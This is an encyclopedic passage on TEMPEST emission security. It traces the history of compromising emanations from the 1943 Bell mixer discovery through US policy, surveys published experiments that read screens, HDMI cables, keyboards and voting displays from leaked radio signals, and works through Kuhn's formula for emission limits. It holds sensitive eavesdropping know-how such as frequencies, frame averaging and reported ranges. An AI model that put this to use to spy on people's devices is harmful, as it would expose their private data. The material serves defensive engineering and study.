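# TEMPEST and emission security standards for classified equipment

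## How equipment leaks information, and how the first rules arose

Computers, printers, keyboards and cipher machines handle data by switching currents on and off, which produces faint radio signals that vary with the data. A compromising emanation is an unintended signal of this kind that reveals the equipment's data to anyone who intercepts and analyses it. TEMPEST is the cover name under which the United States and NATO study and control compromising emanations. Emission security, or EMSEC, covers the measures that keep eavesdroppers from receiving and using them.

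Encryption protects a message in transit, but the keyboard, the cipher machine and the printer all handle the original text. An eavesdropper who can read that text from the equipment's stray signals does not need to break the cipher.

Governments kept the subject largely out of public view until 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck described how to read a computer screen from a distance, and most of the numerical limits are still secret. The early history is better documented, mainly in two accounts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. NSA's *TEMPEST* appeared in the summer 1972 issue of the agency's in-house journal, *Cryptologic Spectrum*; the trade magazine Interference Technology dates its declassification to April 2008. The longer account is Boak (1973), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*,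 a set of lectures that David Boak, a veteran of the agency's work on protecting communications, first gave to its interns and other staff in 1966. The two accounts are not independent sources, because the article follows Boak's tenth lecture almost word for word.

### How the signals get out

Relays, switches and contacts inside a machine start and stop currents, and each abrupt change sends out a pulse of radio energy. Some of the energy radiates through space, for half a mile or more in some of the cases Boak knew of. Some passes into nearby conductors such as power lines, telephone lines, signal cables and water pipes, and can follow them for a mile or more. These conductors need not touch the machine, because a pulse in one wire induces a weaker pulse in a wire beside it. They can also carry the signal farther than open air does, because they guide the energy along their length, while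 a radio wave spreads in all directions.

The coil of a relay also has a magnetic field, which expands and collapses each time the relay operates. A nearby loop antenna can detect each of these changes, allowing an eavesdropper to recover the characters passing through the relay. Magnetic fields are very hard to block, but even strong ones vanish within about 30 feet (9 m), so they matter only where an eavesdropper can get very close.

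In the 1950s NSA noticed a fourth effect in rotor machines, which encipher text with turning wired wheels called rotors. The voltage on the machine's power line varied with the number of rotors moving, so someone measuring it could learn how the rotors were stepping without picking up any of the message's text. Boak thought leaks about a machine's inner workings were worse than leaks of text, because they might allow an opponent to reconstruct the key, the secret setting that protects every message sent while it is in use.

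Equipment also leaks information through sound. NSA placed a small cipher keyboard, the KL-15, a few feet from the handset of a "gray phone", part of a telephone system that encrypted its calls. Testers recorded the sound from another handset about 25 miles away, after the system had encrypted and decrypted it, and found that each key had its own acoustic signature. Without a bugged telephone or a planted microphone in the room, though, eavesdropping on sound is difficult, because a sheet of paper between the keyboard and the microphone is usually enough to spoil the recording. Soundproof tiles make eavesdropping easier, because they remove echoes that would blur the recording. An indicator lamp wired to a data line can also leak information, because its light flickers with the data.

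A trace of the plain text can also slip into the enciphered signal itself, as a tiny irregularity in the timing or shape of the pulses, and travel as far as that signal does. This worried NSA because an opponent could record the transmission from abroad and study it at leisure in a laboratory, without hiding a receiver nearby. NSA had its own listening stations collect samples of American cipher traffic for several years to look for such traces, but Boak reported no proven case in which they had put real traffic at risk.

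Partly because equipment leaks information, engineers divide the wiring of a secure installation into RED and BLACK circuits. RED circuits carry unencrypted classified data. BLACK circuits carry encrypted or unclassified data and may lead outside the building. Navy Radio's *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security* explains that the two must always be kept separate. If a RED signal induces a copy of itself on a BLACK line, that line can carry the classified data out of the building. Separation is difficult in a cipher machine because RED text enters it and BLACK text leaves it, so the two must meet inside.

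### Decibels and the four remedies

Engineers measure the weakening of a signal, or attenuation, in decibels (dB). For a field the definition is

attenuation in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (field strength before ÷ field strength after).

A reduction of 20 dB therefore leaves one tenth of the field strength, 40 dB leaves one hundredth, and 6 dB leaves about half. The unit is convenient because successive losses add up. If a wall reduces the field by 20 dB and the open ground beyond it by another 20 dB, the total reduction is 40 dB.

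The simplest remedy is to keep eavesdroppers far away. In open space the field strength of a radio wave halves each time the distance doubles, a loss of 6 dB, so an eavesdropper at 800 feet receives a signal 20 dB weaker than one at 80 feet. This requires no change to the equipment, but the operator must control the surrounding land.

The other remedies are shielding, filtering and masking. Shielding surrounds the source with a conducting barrier. Filtering blocks unwanted signals on the wires that pass through that barrier. Masking adds electrical noise, or signals from other machines, to hide the signal that leaks information.

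All of these countermeasures are difficult because nobody can predict the frequencies at which a machine will leak. Boak put the range from nearly direct current up to gigahertz frequencies, or billions of cycles a second. Five copies of one model may radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and a single machine changes from day to day with the humidity and the wear on its contacts. A shield has to stop all of these signals, and a filter that does the same becomes large, heavy and expensive. On a signal line, the filter must also let the legitimate cipher signal through while blocking any other signals carried with it. Masking noise strong enough to cover the whole range would disturb television reception and aircraft beacons, and the government's radio regulators objected to that interference.

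### The Bell mixer and the Varick Street test

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy protected much of their teletype traffic with one-time tapes. A teletype sends each character as five pulses, each either on or off. Bell Telephone rented and sold the services the 131-B2 mixer, which combined those pulses with five more from a key tape, sending "on" where the two differed and "off" where they agreed. If the message character is 10110 and the key character is 01100, the mixer sends 11010. A receiver with a copy of the tape can reverse the step. If the key is truly random and nobody uses it twice, no one without the tape can recover the message from the output.

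In 1943 (the online Crypto Museum's date), one of these mixers was running in a Bell laboratory when an engineer noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room each time the machine stepped. Closer examination showed that the plain text could be read from the spikes. The one-time tape was mathematically sound, but the relays had to handle the message before the key disguised it, and their pulses revealed it.

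Bell, which had sold the mixer as secure, now told the Army's Signal Corps that it was not. Its officers doubted that anyone could use such tiny signals outside a laboratory, and by Boak's account they asked for proof before they would interrupt enciphered traffic in wartime. The Bell engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from a Signal Corps cipher center and about 80 feet (24 m) away. They recorded the center's signals for about an hour and, after three or four more hours of work, recovered about 75% of its plain text.

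The test is good evidence that the danger was real in a working office in the middle of a city, but weaker evidence of what an enemy could have done at the time, because the engineers knew the machine thoroughly. Boak remarks that later analysts rarely matched their speed. His account is also second-hand, though it draws on memoranda and conference reports that Bell passed to NSA.

The Signal Corps asked Bell to find a way to stop the leaks. Within about six months, Bell had identified radiated signals, conducted signals and magnetic fields as separate problems, and had proposed shielding, filtering and masking. It then built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with shielding and filters, but had to enclose the machine almost completely to contain the signals. The enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and made the controls hard to reach. The Army also could not make the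 changes in the field, because each mixer would have had to go back for rebuilding.

The Signal Corps rejected the design. Instead, it warned its commanders and advised them to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. That zone had a radius of only 50 feet, so the Bell engineers on Varick Street, 80 feet away, would have been outside it.

### Forgotten and found again

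Boak writes that after the war the people involved went home, the files were scattered or destroyed, and the problem was "plain forgotten", but at least at first it was not forgotten everywhere. *Letter to Bob from John*, dated 9 September 1945 and later released by the CIA, already covers most of the essentials. It lists many machines and the kind of signal each gives off. One type radiated strong plain text while deciphering and nothing recognizable while enciphering, depending on where in the process the sparks occurred. The letter gives the ordinary danger range as 20 to 25 yards with simple portable equipment, which is again more than 50 feet.

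He worried more about signals carried by wires than about those radiated through the air. When his colleagues tested one unsuppressed machine, they could hear the plain text through the air only 10 or 15 feet beyond their own building. But the signal had also reached the telephone wires, and they could hear it plainly much farther along the line by induction, without touching the wires. He had also seen the problem solved by a screened cage with filters, or "traps", on every wire that left it. Because the letter dates from the time and comes from outside NSA, it independently supports the core of Boak's story.

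In 1951 the CIA experimented with the same 131-B2 mixer and told the military code-makers that it had read plain text about a quarter of a mile (400 m) down the signal line. Boak treats this as a rediscovery, and it is unclear whether the CIA's technicians knew of the 1945 letter. Engineers quickly built filters for the power and signal lines. The filters dealt with conducted signals fairly well but did nothing about radiation through space.

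The Armed Forces Security Agency, NSA's predecessor, wrote to all US signals intelligence sites and gave them three options. A site could control the ground for 200 feet (61 m) in every direction around its cipher center, run at least ten teletypes at once so that their signals would mask one another, or obtain a waiver on grounds of operational necessity. Boak dates the letter to November 1953 with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable because NSA had replaced the older agency a year before.

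Both accounts describe the 200-foot limit as "quite arbitrary". Nobody had evidence that interception failed beyond it. The authorities chose the largest zone they believed most stations could control, knowing that interception with the instruments of the day was much harder at that distance than close in.

Measurements soon exceeded it. In *Stenafax Duplicating Machine* (April 1954), the director of NSA warned the other intelligence agencies about an office copier. Tests indicated that its signals might be strong enough for someone to intercept them and recover the text from more than 1,200 feet away. He urged the agencies not to copy the most sensitive intercept material on it until there was a remedy, and added that nobody knew whether anyone was exploiting the leak.

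A later test at the Naval Security Station in Washington exposed a weakness in the rule about ten teletypes. A van full of receivers picked up a jumble of signals close to a building where dozens of machines were running. Most of the signals faded as the van drove away, but those from an automatic typewriter called a Justowriter were still readable from about 600 feet, and the crew judged that they would carry several blocks farther. Machines with signals of similar strength may hide one another, but a much stronger signal stands out once the receiver moves back.

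### Quieter machines

NSA now tested the rest of its cipher machines and found that every one of them radiated. In the years to 1955, engineers tried several fixes. They altered teletypes so that all the relays operated together, producing one spike per character instead of five, but the height of the spike varied with the character, so analysts could still read it. They tried a balanced arrangement of ten wires meant to make every character look alike, but could not keep it in balance. They even tried hydraulics instead of electricity. Boak concedes that his colleagues found new leaks faster than they fixed old ones, and suspects this was because attack was more exciting work than defense.

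The Naval Research Laboratory had the first real success in late 1956. Its engineers gave up trying to contain strong signals and instead made the signals weak, running the critical circuits at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, and at very small currents. NSA immediately adopted this technique, called low-level keying. Components whose signals had in theory been usable at half a mile were now undetectable beyond 20 feet.

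Those two distances differ by a factor of about 130. If field strength falls in inverse proportion to distance, the improvement is roughly 42 dB, about what a cut from 120 volts to one volt would give. This comparison is rough because Boak publishes no field measurements, the new mixers also had some shielding and filtering, and field strength falls more steeply close to a source.

The people who ran the communications centers expected the low voltages to be unreliable wherever a cipher machine had to drive distant printers, or several printers at once. NSA therefore let centers run its next major cipher machine, the KW-26, at either the low voltage or the old, higher one. Almost all the installations went ahead without full suppression, including those on the network that carried the most urgent intelligence reports.

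### From fifty feet to a national policy

In 1958 the Military Communications-Electronics Board, which worked under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, adopted the first broad policy. It aimed to keep the services from processing classified information on equipment that radiated beyond the normal limits of physical control around a typical installation, which the board set at 50 feet (15 m).

Boak says the 50-foot limit, like the 200-foot rule, was somewhat arbitrary. The 200-foot rule set how much ground a commander should control around whatever machines he had, while the 50-foot limit gave designers a target, as NATO's equipment levels do today. An NSA document called NAG-1 turned that target into a laboratory test. It specified the measurements, the required instrument sensitivity and the procedure, and it included a set of curves. If a machine's emissions rose above the curves, testers had to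 assume that someone could detect them beyond 50 feet, and the machine needed more suppression. Boak describes the curves but gives no values.

The policy came with no money, deadline or order of priority. Canada and the United Kingdom adopted it in 1959. The first national plan for communications security, written that year, stated that the problem extended to any equipment that processed classified information, including computers. In 1960 the US Communications Security Board, the interdepartmental body for such questions, set up a special committee on compromising emanations.

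The committee's first problem was the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that could also punch tapes and cards. The intelligence agencies had it in mind as a standard device for getting data into and out of their computers. Tests showed that it and similar machines emitted the strongest signals of any equipment in wide use for classified work. Signals from an ordinary unsuppressed teletype were hard to read much beyond 200 feet through open space. In field tests, the Flexowriter's signals were readable at up to 3,200 feet (975 m), and typically at more than 1,000 feet, even amid heavy electrical noise.

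On the committee's advice, the board banned existing Flexowriters from classified work overseas. Inside the United States, it allowed them only for information marked CONFIDENTIAL, the lowest of three classification levels, and only with a 400-foot security zone. Testers had just read the machine from much farther away. Exceptions were possible for machines in an approved shielded enclosure, a room with a continuous conducting skin, or under a waiver. Few users could afford the technical fixes. The CIA stopped using the machines, while most signals intelligence sites kept using them under waivers and accepted the risk.

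It is hard to judge from the public record how much of this effort responded to a real opponent. In 1962 a US officer in Japan, inspecting the 200-foot zone around his small cipher center, found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet away. The hospital roof also held many television antennas, all facing Tokyo except one that pointed at the center. The hidden antenna was gone by the next day, before anyone could examine it. In 1964 searchers at the US embassy in Moscow found more than 40 microphones and a large metal grid, with a wire leading away, buried in the ceiling above the State Department's communications area. Soviet interference standards from 1954 were already much stricter for teletypes than for industrial motors, which are far noisier.

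These finds are suggestive, but none proves that anyone recovered a message. Boak estimated that a few American installations, "but very few of them", were probably under attack, and that the results were fragmentary and costly to obtain. He also thought an opponent still had cheaper methods, such as stealing keys or listening to unencrypted traffic. He expected opponents to take more interest in emanations as those methods yielded less.

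The committee meanwhile spent two years turning the military policy into one that would bind the whole government, and cleared the text with about 22 agencies. The new policy made NAG-1 the standard for future purchases and called for a deadline for removing unsuppressed equipment. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, signed the implementing order, Directive 5200.19, in December 1964. Each department then had to write its own rules to carry it out, and NSA's did not take effect until June 1966.

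As work began, the likely cost looked staggering, and it became clear that some of the money was being wasted. A line inside a metal conduit may not need wide separation from its neighbors, because the conduit already isolates it. A machine that hardly radiates may not need heavy filters on its signal line, because the line has little to pick up. It made little sense to spend heavily on suppressing radiation through space in a missile silo, where nobody could plausibly get near enough to listen. In 1965 NSA reviewed all the published standards together and issued Circular 90-9, which advised agencies to choose countermeasures based on the installation, its surroundings, the sensitivity of the traffic and the equipment in use.

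## What researchers have recovered from leaking signals, and from how far

In Circular 90-9, NSA advised agencies to fit their countermeasures to each installation. To do that, an engineer must estimate how far away an eavesdropper could be and still recover useful information. Anyone outside government has to base that estimate on published experiments, nearly all of them on screens and keyboards.

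Some experimenters recovered readable text from leaking signals, while others detected only a signature, a pattern that shows which of a few known things the equipment is doing. A signature can remain detectable through noise that would make text unreadable, but it is useful only to someone who already knows what the equipment might be doing.

### Why a screen is an easy target

A computer's graphics chip reads the whole screen image from memory 60 to 85 times a second and sends it to the display pixel by pixel, even if nothing on the screen has changed. Each time the current in the cable switches, the cable gives off a short radio pulse. That pulse may be weaker than the surrounding noise, but it repeats in the next frame, while the noise changes. An eavesdropper can therefore average many frames until the picture stands out, as the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn explained in *Eavesdropping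 attacks on computer displays* (2006).

When a receiver adds up N frames, the picture grows in proportion to N, while random noise partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of N. The gain in signal over noise is

gain in dB = 10 × log₁₀ N.

In *Compromising emanations*, Kuhn (2003) describes an example where averaging 1,024 frames, about 12 seconds of video, gives a gain of 30 dB. In open space, an eavesdropper would get the same gain by moving about 32 times closer.

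He also measured the effect on text. With an antenna 3 m from a cathode-ray monitor, in an ordinary office building full of other computers, he recorded a page of small type and had software identify each character. When he averaged 256 frames (about three and a half seconds of video), the software misread 0.13% of the characters. With 16 frames it misread 34%, and "It is well known that" came out as "it Ic weII=kocwn=tHat". A person can still read this because most of the wrong letters look like the right ones. The test favored the eavesdropper, since every character had the same width and the software took its reference letters from the same recording.

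Averaging also separates the signals of different computers. The receiver has to match the target's frame rate to about eight digits, and the clocks of two identical computers differ by more than that margin. When the receiver is matched to one computer, the other's picture drifts across the frame and averages out to an even background. This is another weakness of the old rule about ten teletypes.

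The pixel rate tells an eavesdropper where in the radio spectrum to look:

pixel rate = pixels per line × lines per frame × frames per second.

A video signal includes blanking, the short intervals between lines and between frames when the cable carries no picture. Counting blanking, a common 1,920 × 1,080 screen refreshed 60 times a second has 2,200 pixels per line and 1,125 lines per frame. Its pixel rate is therefore 2,200 × 1,125 × 60 = 148.5 million a second, or 148.5 MHz. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Deep-TEMPEST* that most of the power leaking from HDMI, the usual digital video cable, lies near the first few multiples of this rate. An eavesdropper has few combinations of resolution and timing to try (64 in one version of HDMI).

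Equipment that sends its data only once is harder to eavesdrop on, though parts of the data may still be repetitive. A laser printer draws a page in very fine lines, and each line is nearly the same as the one before. Kuhn estimates that an eavesdropper could average the lines in groups of 16 and still read the text.

### Van Eck and the television set

Wim van Eck, of the Dutch post and telephone company's research laboratory, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) that an ordinary television could display the text from a computer terminal some distance away. The terminals built up their pictures the same way a television does, so the leaked signal lacked only the timing pulses that hold the picture still. Van Eck put the cost of supplying them at about $15. Until then, people had generally assumed that only professionals with sophisticated equipment could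 eavesdrop in this way.

Using a simple antenna at a test site for radio interference, one researcher received a clear picture from terminals in plastic cases at about 50 m and from those in metal cases at about 10 m. All the terminals he tested met the interference limits then proposed for office equipment, so those limits, which are meant to protect nearby radio reception, evidently do not prevent eavesdropping.

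Van Eck's often-quoted range of 1 km is an estimate. He allowed at least 10 dB for a better antenna, about 3 dB for reflections, and an unstated amount because the terminals radiated most strongly at frequencies his television could not receive. In open space, a signal weakens by 26 dB between 50 m and 1 km, so the unstated amount has to be about 13 dB. That is plausible, since he measured resonances that raised the emissions by up to 15 dB, but he reports no trial at a measured distance of 1 km. His estimate of 200 m for metal cases involves the same twentyfold increase in distance.

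Van Eck's team also used the method from a car park to photograph the text on a word processor in use inside the building, which convinced skeptics in his own organization. In February 1985 he and the BBC drove a van with a 10 m mast around London and picked up screens inside buildings. Many people watched the van in broad daylight, and nobody asked what it was doing. Van Eck did not disclose what they had read and said only that the distance was "large", so the trial is hard to use in a threat estimate.

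Some people had even received such pictures by accident. The Dutch radio authorities had several complaints from people whose televisions were picking up information from a nearby travel agency.

### Flat panels and digital cables

*Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (Kuhn, 2004) showed that some flat-panel displays were vulnerable to eavesdropping, although many people had believed they were safe because they work at low voltages and have no picture tube. Kuhn placed an antenna 10 m from a laptop, with two offices and three plasterboard walls in between. After averaging 12 frames, or 0.16 seconds of video, he could easily read the text in a window on the laptop's screen. The signal came from the short cable that ran through the laptop's hinge to the panel.

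The signal was 18 dB weaker at 10 m through the walls than at 3 m in the same room. Distance alone explains about 10 dB of this loss, so each plasterboard wall contributed only 2 to 3 dB. The laptop's digital link also gave a fuller picture than a cathode-ray tube. A tube mainly reveals the vertical edges of letters, where its beam switches on or off. On the digital link, each color had its own bit pattern and therefore its own brightness in the recovered image.

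Kuhn then read a desktop flat panel from 3 m away through leakage from its DVI cable, an older digital connection that encodes video the same way as HDMI. The result depended heavily on the colors displayed. A pair he had chosen to leak strongly gave an excellent signal, while black on white was much weaker or showed up only at another frequency. He used a receiver built for TEMPEST testing and considered his equipment comparable to a well-funded professional eavesdropper's.

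Longer ranges have been reported for modern displays, but in less detail. The technology site Engadget reported that Kuhn had read a presentation on an exhibition stand 25 m away. Kuhn (2007), in an online comment on a demonstration at the 2006 CeBIT trade fair, probably the same event, called the quality of the eavesdropped signal "much worse". Fernández and colleagues cite a 2020 conference paper by Pieterjan De Meulemeester and others whose title describes reading a high-definition display from 80 m "under realistic circumstances". The title does not specify the equipment or the picture quality, both of which affect how the figure can be used.

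HDMI is harder to eavesdrop on than the analog cables before it. It sends each stream of data over two wires with opposite voltages, whose fields should cancel, but the pulses do not line up perfectly and a small residue escapes. HDMI also encodes each 8-bit color value as 10 bits, so two similar shades can produce very different signals. Older eavesdropping software treated the signal as analog and produced murky pictures.

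Fernández and colleagues instead trained a neural network to turn the received signal back into the original image. They used about 3,500 pairs of images and signals, about 1,300 of them real captures and the rest simulated. To score the result, they ran character-recognition software on the recovered image and the original. On real captures, the older method left 92% of the characters wrong. A network trained only on real captures got 35% wrong, and one trained first on simulations and then on real captures got just under 30% wrong. When the network trained on simulations first, a tenth of the real captures was enough to match the 35%. An attacker could therefore do most of the training without access to equipment like the target's.

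The study provides little information about distance because the antenna stood close to the cable. The researchers wanted to improve recovery where older software already produced a usable signal. The network was sensitive to change. In one example with a different screen resolution, it got half the characters wrong. Adding noise to the displayed image, too faint for the user to notice, made most of the recovered text illegible.

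### Keystrokes

The USB keyboard that Bari, Xie and colleagues tested in *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) reports a keypress in an exchange lasting about 80 microseconds. An eavesdropper cannot average this brief signal over several seconds, as he can with the repeated signal from a still picture. But he needs to distinguish only a limited set of patterns, because a keyboard has only about a hundred keys.

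In 2009 Martin Vuagnoux and Sylvain Pasini tested several types of keyboard. Bari and colleagues report that the pair identified keystrokes with 95% accuracy from older keyboards with a PS/2 plug, both in an office and in a residential building. Those keyboards leak strongly because they send a clock signal along a separate wire. With USB keyboards, at up to 3 m, Vuagnoux and Pasini could only narrow each keystroke to about five candidates. For an eight-character password, that still leaves only about 390,000 (5⁸) possibilities, which a computer can try quickly if nothing limits the number of guesses.

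Bari and colleagues studied signals leaking from repaired USB keyboard cables, since staff at a remote government post may have to mend a broken cable themselves. An intact USB keyboard leaks very little because its two data wires carry opposite signals, twist around each other and run inside a metal shield. The researchers cut one data wire and soldered it back together, and the joint acted as a small antenna. They identified all 70 keystrokes in their test from a corridor 12 m away, through a wall 14 cm thick. Their maximum range was 9.4 m outside a building and 3.8 m on an open driveway, where they identified between 68 and 70 keystrokes correctly.

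Oddly, the longest range was through a wall and the shortest was in the open. The researchers suggest that nearby electronic equipment picked up the signal and passed it on, and that the corridor guided it. This would fit what NSA had learned about pipes and power lines, but the researchers did not test either explanation separately.

The experimental setup also made eavesdropping much easier. Wires attached to the keyboard triggered the oscilloscope, so the receiver did not have to detect an 80-microsecond burst unaided. In the corridor test, the oscilloscope was in the room with the keyboard while the antenna was outside. The team shielded the attached wires and checked that the trace went flat when they disconnected the antenna, but this may not rule out some pickup along the antenna's cable. The result is good evidence that a careless repair greatly strengthens a keyboard's emissions,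 but weaker evidence that a spy could read a keyboard from 12 m.

Wrapping the repaired cable in eight layers of aluminum foil cut the emission by up to 30 dB but did not eliminate it. Bari and colleagues recommend that a very sensitive facility replace the cable.

### A voting screen through a wall

In 2026 a research group based at the Federal University of Technology – Paraná in Brazil published several studies of whether someone could learn a vote from outside the polling room. The researchers had no real voting machine, so they used ordinary monitors to display the official voting interface, which the electoral authority publishes for training.

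Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz (2026), in *Demo*, found that the voting screen, which has strong contrast and very little on it, produced a simple, distinctive peak in the spectrum that was still visible through a masonry wall. They also point out that polling stations ban other electronic devices, which removes much of the interference an eavesdropper would face in an office.

Brito, Teodoro and colleagues (2026), in *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?*, read the candidate's number from about 1 m away through one masonry wall. At greater distances or through more walls, they could not recover a legible picture. Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking*, read the number 91 as live video from about 45 cm, also through masonry. They found a usable frequency in about ten seconds.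 They describe how an accomplice watching the door could report who was voting, so that the eavesdropper could link the vote to a name.

These experiments do not show that Brazil's machines are vulnerable. According to Brito and colleagues, the specifications for the two newest models require enough attenuation to make such an attack infeasible beyond half a meter, and the monitors tested had no such protection. The task was also easier than reading a document, because the eavesdropper had to read only a large number on a nearly empty screen.

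An eavesdropper may not need to reconstruct the image on a screen if the secret has only a few possible values, because a distinctive signal can be enough to reveal it. Hyeda and colleagues describe work from 2007 in which Gonggrijp and Hengeveld studied a Dutch voting machine, the Nedap ES3B. The way its display refreshed, and bursts of display data that differed between candidates, revealed information about the voter's choice. The researchers did not report an image of the screen.

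### From the experiment to a real building

| Experiment | Farthest measured reading | What came through | What helped the eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Eck, 1985 | Terminal at 50 m (plastic case) or 10 m (metal) | Clear picture | A purpose-built measuring site |
| Kuhn, 2004 | Laptop at 10 m, three plasterboard walls | Easily readable text | Specialist receiver, unchanging screen |
| Fernández and colleagues, 2024 | HDMI cable, antenna close by | About 65–70% of characters | Training on the same screen mode |
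| Bari and colleagues, 2025 | Repaired keyboard at 12 m, one wall | All 70 keystrokes | Recording triggered by wires on the keyboard |
| Brito and colleagues, 2026 | Monitor at about 1 m, one masonry wall | Candidate's number | Large digits, known display settings |

The Brazilian researchers used a general-purpose software radio and a household television antenna, and their failure beyond one wall shows the limits of that equipment. A state with directional antennas, better receivers and more time could probably do better against the same monitor. The difference between 50 m in 1985 and 1 m in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the achievable range has declined.

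The wall can matter more than the distance. Bari and colleagues measured a loss of 20 to 30 dB through 14 cm of concrete, compared with Kuhn's figure of 2 to 3 dB for plasterboard. Moving 10 to 32 times farther away in open space causes the same loss as the concrete, so Kuhn's 10 m is a poor estimate of the range in a concrete building.

Outside the laboratory, an eavesdropper also has to find the right machine, pick a frequency that broadcasters aren't using and hope that the screen image stays unchanged long enough to average the signal. Apart from the Varick Street test, van Eck's trials in the car park and in London come closest to these conditions.

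Kuhn found few published cases in which anyone had profited from compromising emanations. During the First World War, German troops listened to Allied field telephones, which used the ground as their return wire, by driving metal spikes into the earth and amplifying the voltage between them. A second case comes from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former scientist at MI5, the British security service. By his account, British intelligence tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London in 1960 and found that the plain text was leaking through the cipher machine as a faint second signal alongside the enciphered traffic. In both cases, the eavesdroppers used currents in the ground or a cable rather than radio waves.

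There is less public evidence on equipment without a screen or keyboard. Kuhn's 2006 survey mentions a demonstration that used an antenna 5 m away to extract secret values from an encryption module inside a server. Bari and colleagues cite work that used a graphics processor's emissions to identify the architecture of a neural network, rather than the data it was processing.

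## Calculating how weak an emission must be

Each of these experiments measured one machine in one place. To apply the results to a different building, an engineer has to calculate how changes in distance, wall thickness or receiver would affect what an eavesdropper could pick up. The reasoning behind the official US and NATO limits remains secret. Kuhn published the main open alternative in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), as a proposal for a civilian standard. He assumed an eavesdropper with certain equipment at a certain distance, then calculated the strongest emission that would still be useless to that eavesdropper. His figures are for radio signals from video displays.

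### The reception formula

An eavesdropper's success depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N), the strength of the signal compared with the noise that arrives with it. In decibels, Kuhn's formula is

S/N = emitted field + antenna gain + processing gain − distance loss − wall loss − background noise − receiver noise.

The emitted field and the background noise are field strengths, measured in decibels above one microvolt per meter (dBµV/m). A field of 20 dBµV/m is 10 microvolts per meter. The other terms are ratios, expressed in plain decibels.

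| Term | Kuhn's value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna gain | 16 dB | Six small directional antennas working together |
| Processing gain | 15 dB | Averaging of 32 frames |
| Distance loss | 30 dB | Test antenna at 1 m, eavesdropper at 30 m |
| Wall loss | 5 dB | One or two ordinary walls |
| Background noise | 27 dBµV/m | Quiet rural site, 50 MHz bandwidth |
| Receiver noise | 10 dB | A commercial TEMPEST receiver |
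| Permitted S/N | 0 dB | 10 dB below what readable text requires |

Solving for the emitted field gives 0 + 30 + 5 + 27 + 10 − 16 − 15 = 41 dBµV/m. This is the strongest field Kuhn would permit 1 m from the equipment, for a receiver with a 50 MHz bandwidth.

He set the permitted S/N at 0 dB because a person needs at least 10 dB to read text, and character-recognition software might work at a few decibels less. That margin may be too small for a secret with only a few possible values, such as a vote.

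The antenna gain compares the eavesdropper's antenna with one that receives equally from all directions. Kuhn chose the Yagi, the type used for rooftop television reception. A short Yagi with four elements has a gain of 8.6 dB, and each doubling of the number of antennas adds a little under 3 dB. At 350 MHz, a group of six measures 0.43 × 1.3 × 1.1 m, small enough to hide behind a window or in a vehicle. The size grows with the wavelength, so at 100 MHz the same group would be about 4.5 m wide. The assumed 16 dB therefore overestimates the eavesdropper's likely gain at low frequencies.

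The processing gain of 15 dB comes from averaging 32 frames. Kuhn argued that an eavesdropper who saw nothing after 32 frames, about half a second of video, would find it hard to aim the antenna, tune the receiver and match the frame rate. This is probably his most outdated assumption. As he pointed out, software can search a recording for the exact repetition rate, and the main obstacle in 2005 was that an oscilloscope's memory held only 10 to 100 frames. Memory is now far cheaper. If a screen stays unchanged for about three minutes, an eavesdropper could in principle average 10,000 frames and gain 40 dB, 25 dB more than Kuhn allowed. The software would have to track the drift of the computer's clock to within half a pixel over the whole recording.

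Bandwidth, the range of frequencies the receiver takes in, affects both signal and noise. A sharp pulse's voltage grows in proportion to the bandwidth because its frequency components are in phase, while the voltage of random noise, whose components are not, grows only with the square root of the bandwidth. Going from 1 MHz to 50 MHz raises the pulse by 34 dB and the noise by 17 dB, a net gain of 17 dB for the eavesdropper. A wider band would probably take in strong broadcasting stations, so Kuhn chose 50 MHz as a compromise.

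### Distance, and where the rule fails

In open space, moving the antenna from distance d₁ to distance d₂ costs

distance loss in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (d₂ ÷ d₁).

An emission is therefore 26 dB weaker at 20 m than at 1 m, and 40 dB weaker at 100 m. US radio regulators use the same rule to convert limits above 1 GHz from one test distance to another, at 20 dB for each factor of ten in distance (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations).

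The rule holds only in the far field, where the energy travels outward as a wave. For a small source, the far field begins at a distance of roughly the wavelength divided by 2π, which is about 0.24 m at 200 MHz and 480 m at 100 kHz. Closer in, the magnetic field of a small coil falls with the cube of the distance, so it drops by 78 dB between 1 m and 20 m instead of 26 dB.

An engineer who measures a low-frequency field at 1 m and applies the ordinary rule will overestimate the danger at 20 m. Using the same rule to work inward from a measurement at 20 m underestimates the field at 1 m by 52 dB, which could leave an eavesdropper in the next room with a strong signal. Kuhn excluded low-frequency magnetic signals from his limits for this kind of source.

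The formula is unsafe for signals that travel along a conductor because it can overestimate the loss. The loss depends on the conductor and its connections, and a signal may lose much less than 40 dB over 100 m of cable. Engineers use the term fortuitous conductor for a pipe, duct, cable or beam that happens to carry a signal out of a protected area. Gabrielson's training slides on secure facilities, *TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design* (2002), list fortuitous conductors as a separate item in a vulnerability analysis, alongside losses from distance and from the building. Interference standards also treat conducted signals separately. The Canadian standard, ISED's *Information Technology Equipment (including Digital Apparatus)* (2020), limits the voltage on a device's mains connection between 150 kHz and 30 MHz, and limits the radiated field only above 30 MHz.

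Buildings complicate the rule further. Kuhn cites a 900 MHz office model in which distance and walls together weaken the signal by 33 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. In that model, the signal loses 43 dB between 1 m and 20 m on the same floor, and another 9 dB if it passes through one floor. Along a corridor, where the walls reflect the signal forward, it loses only about 23 dB over the same distance. At lower frequencies, the field inside a building can vary by 20 dB within a single meter. An eavesdropper can move a handheld antenna to find a strong spot, so it isn't safe to rely on an average loss for the building.

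### A device exactly at the civilian limit

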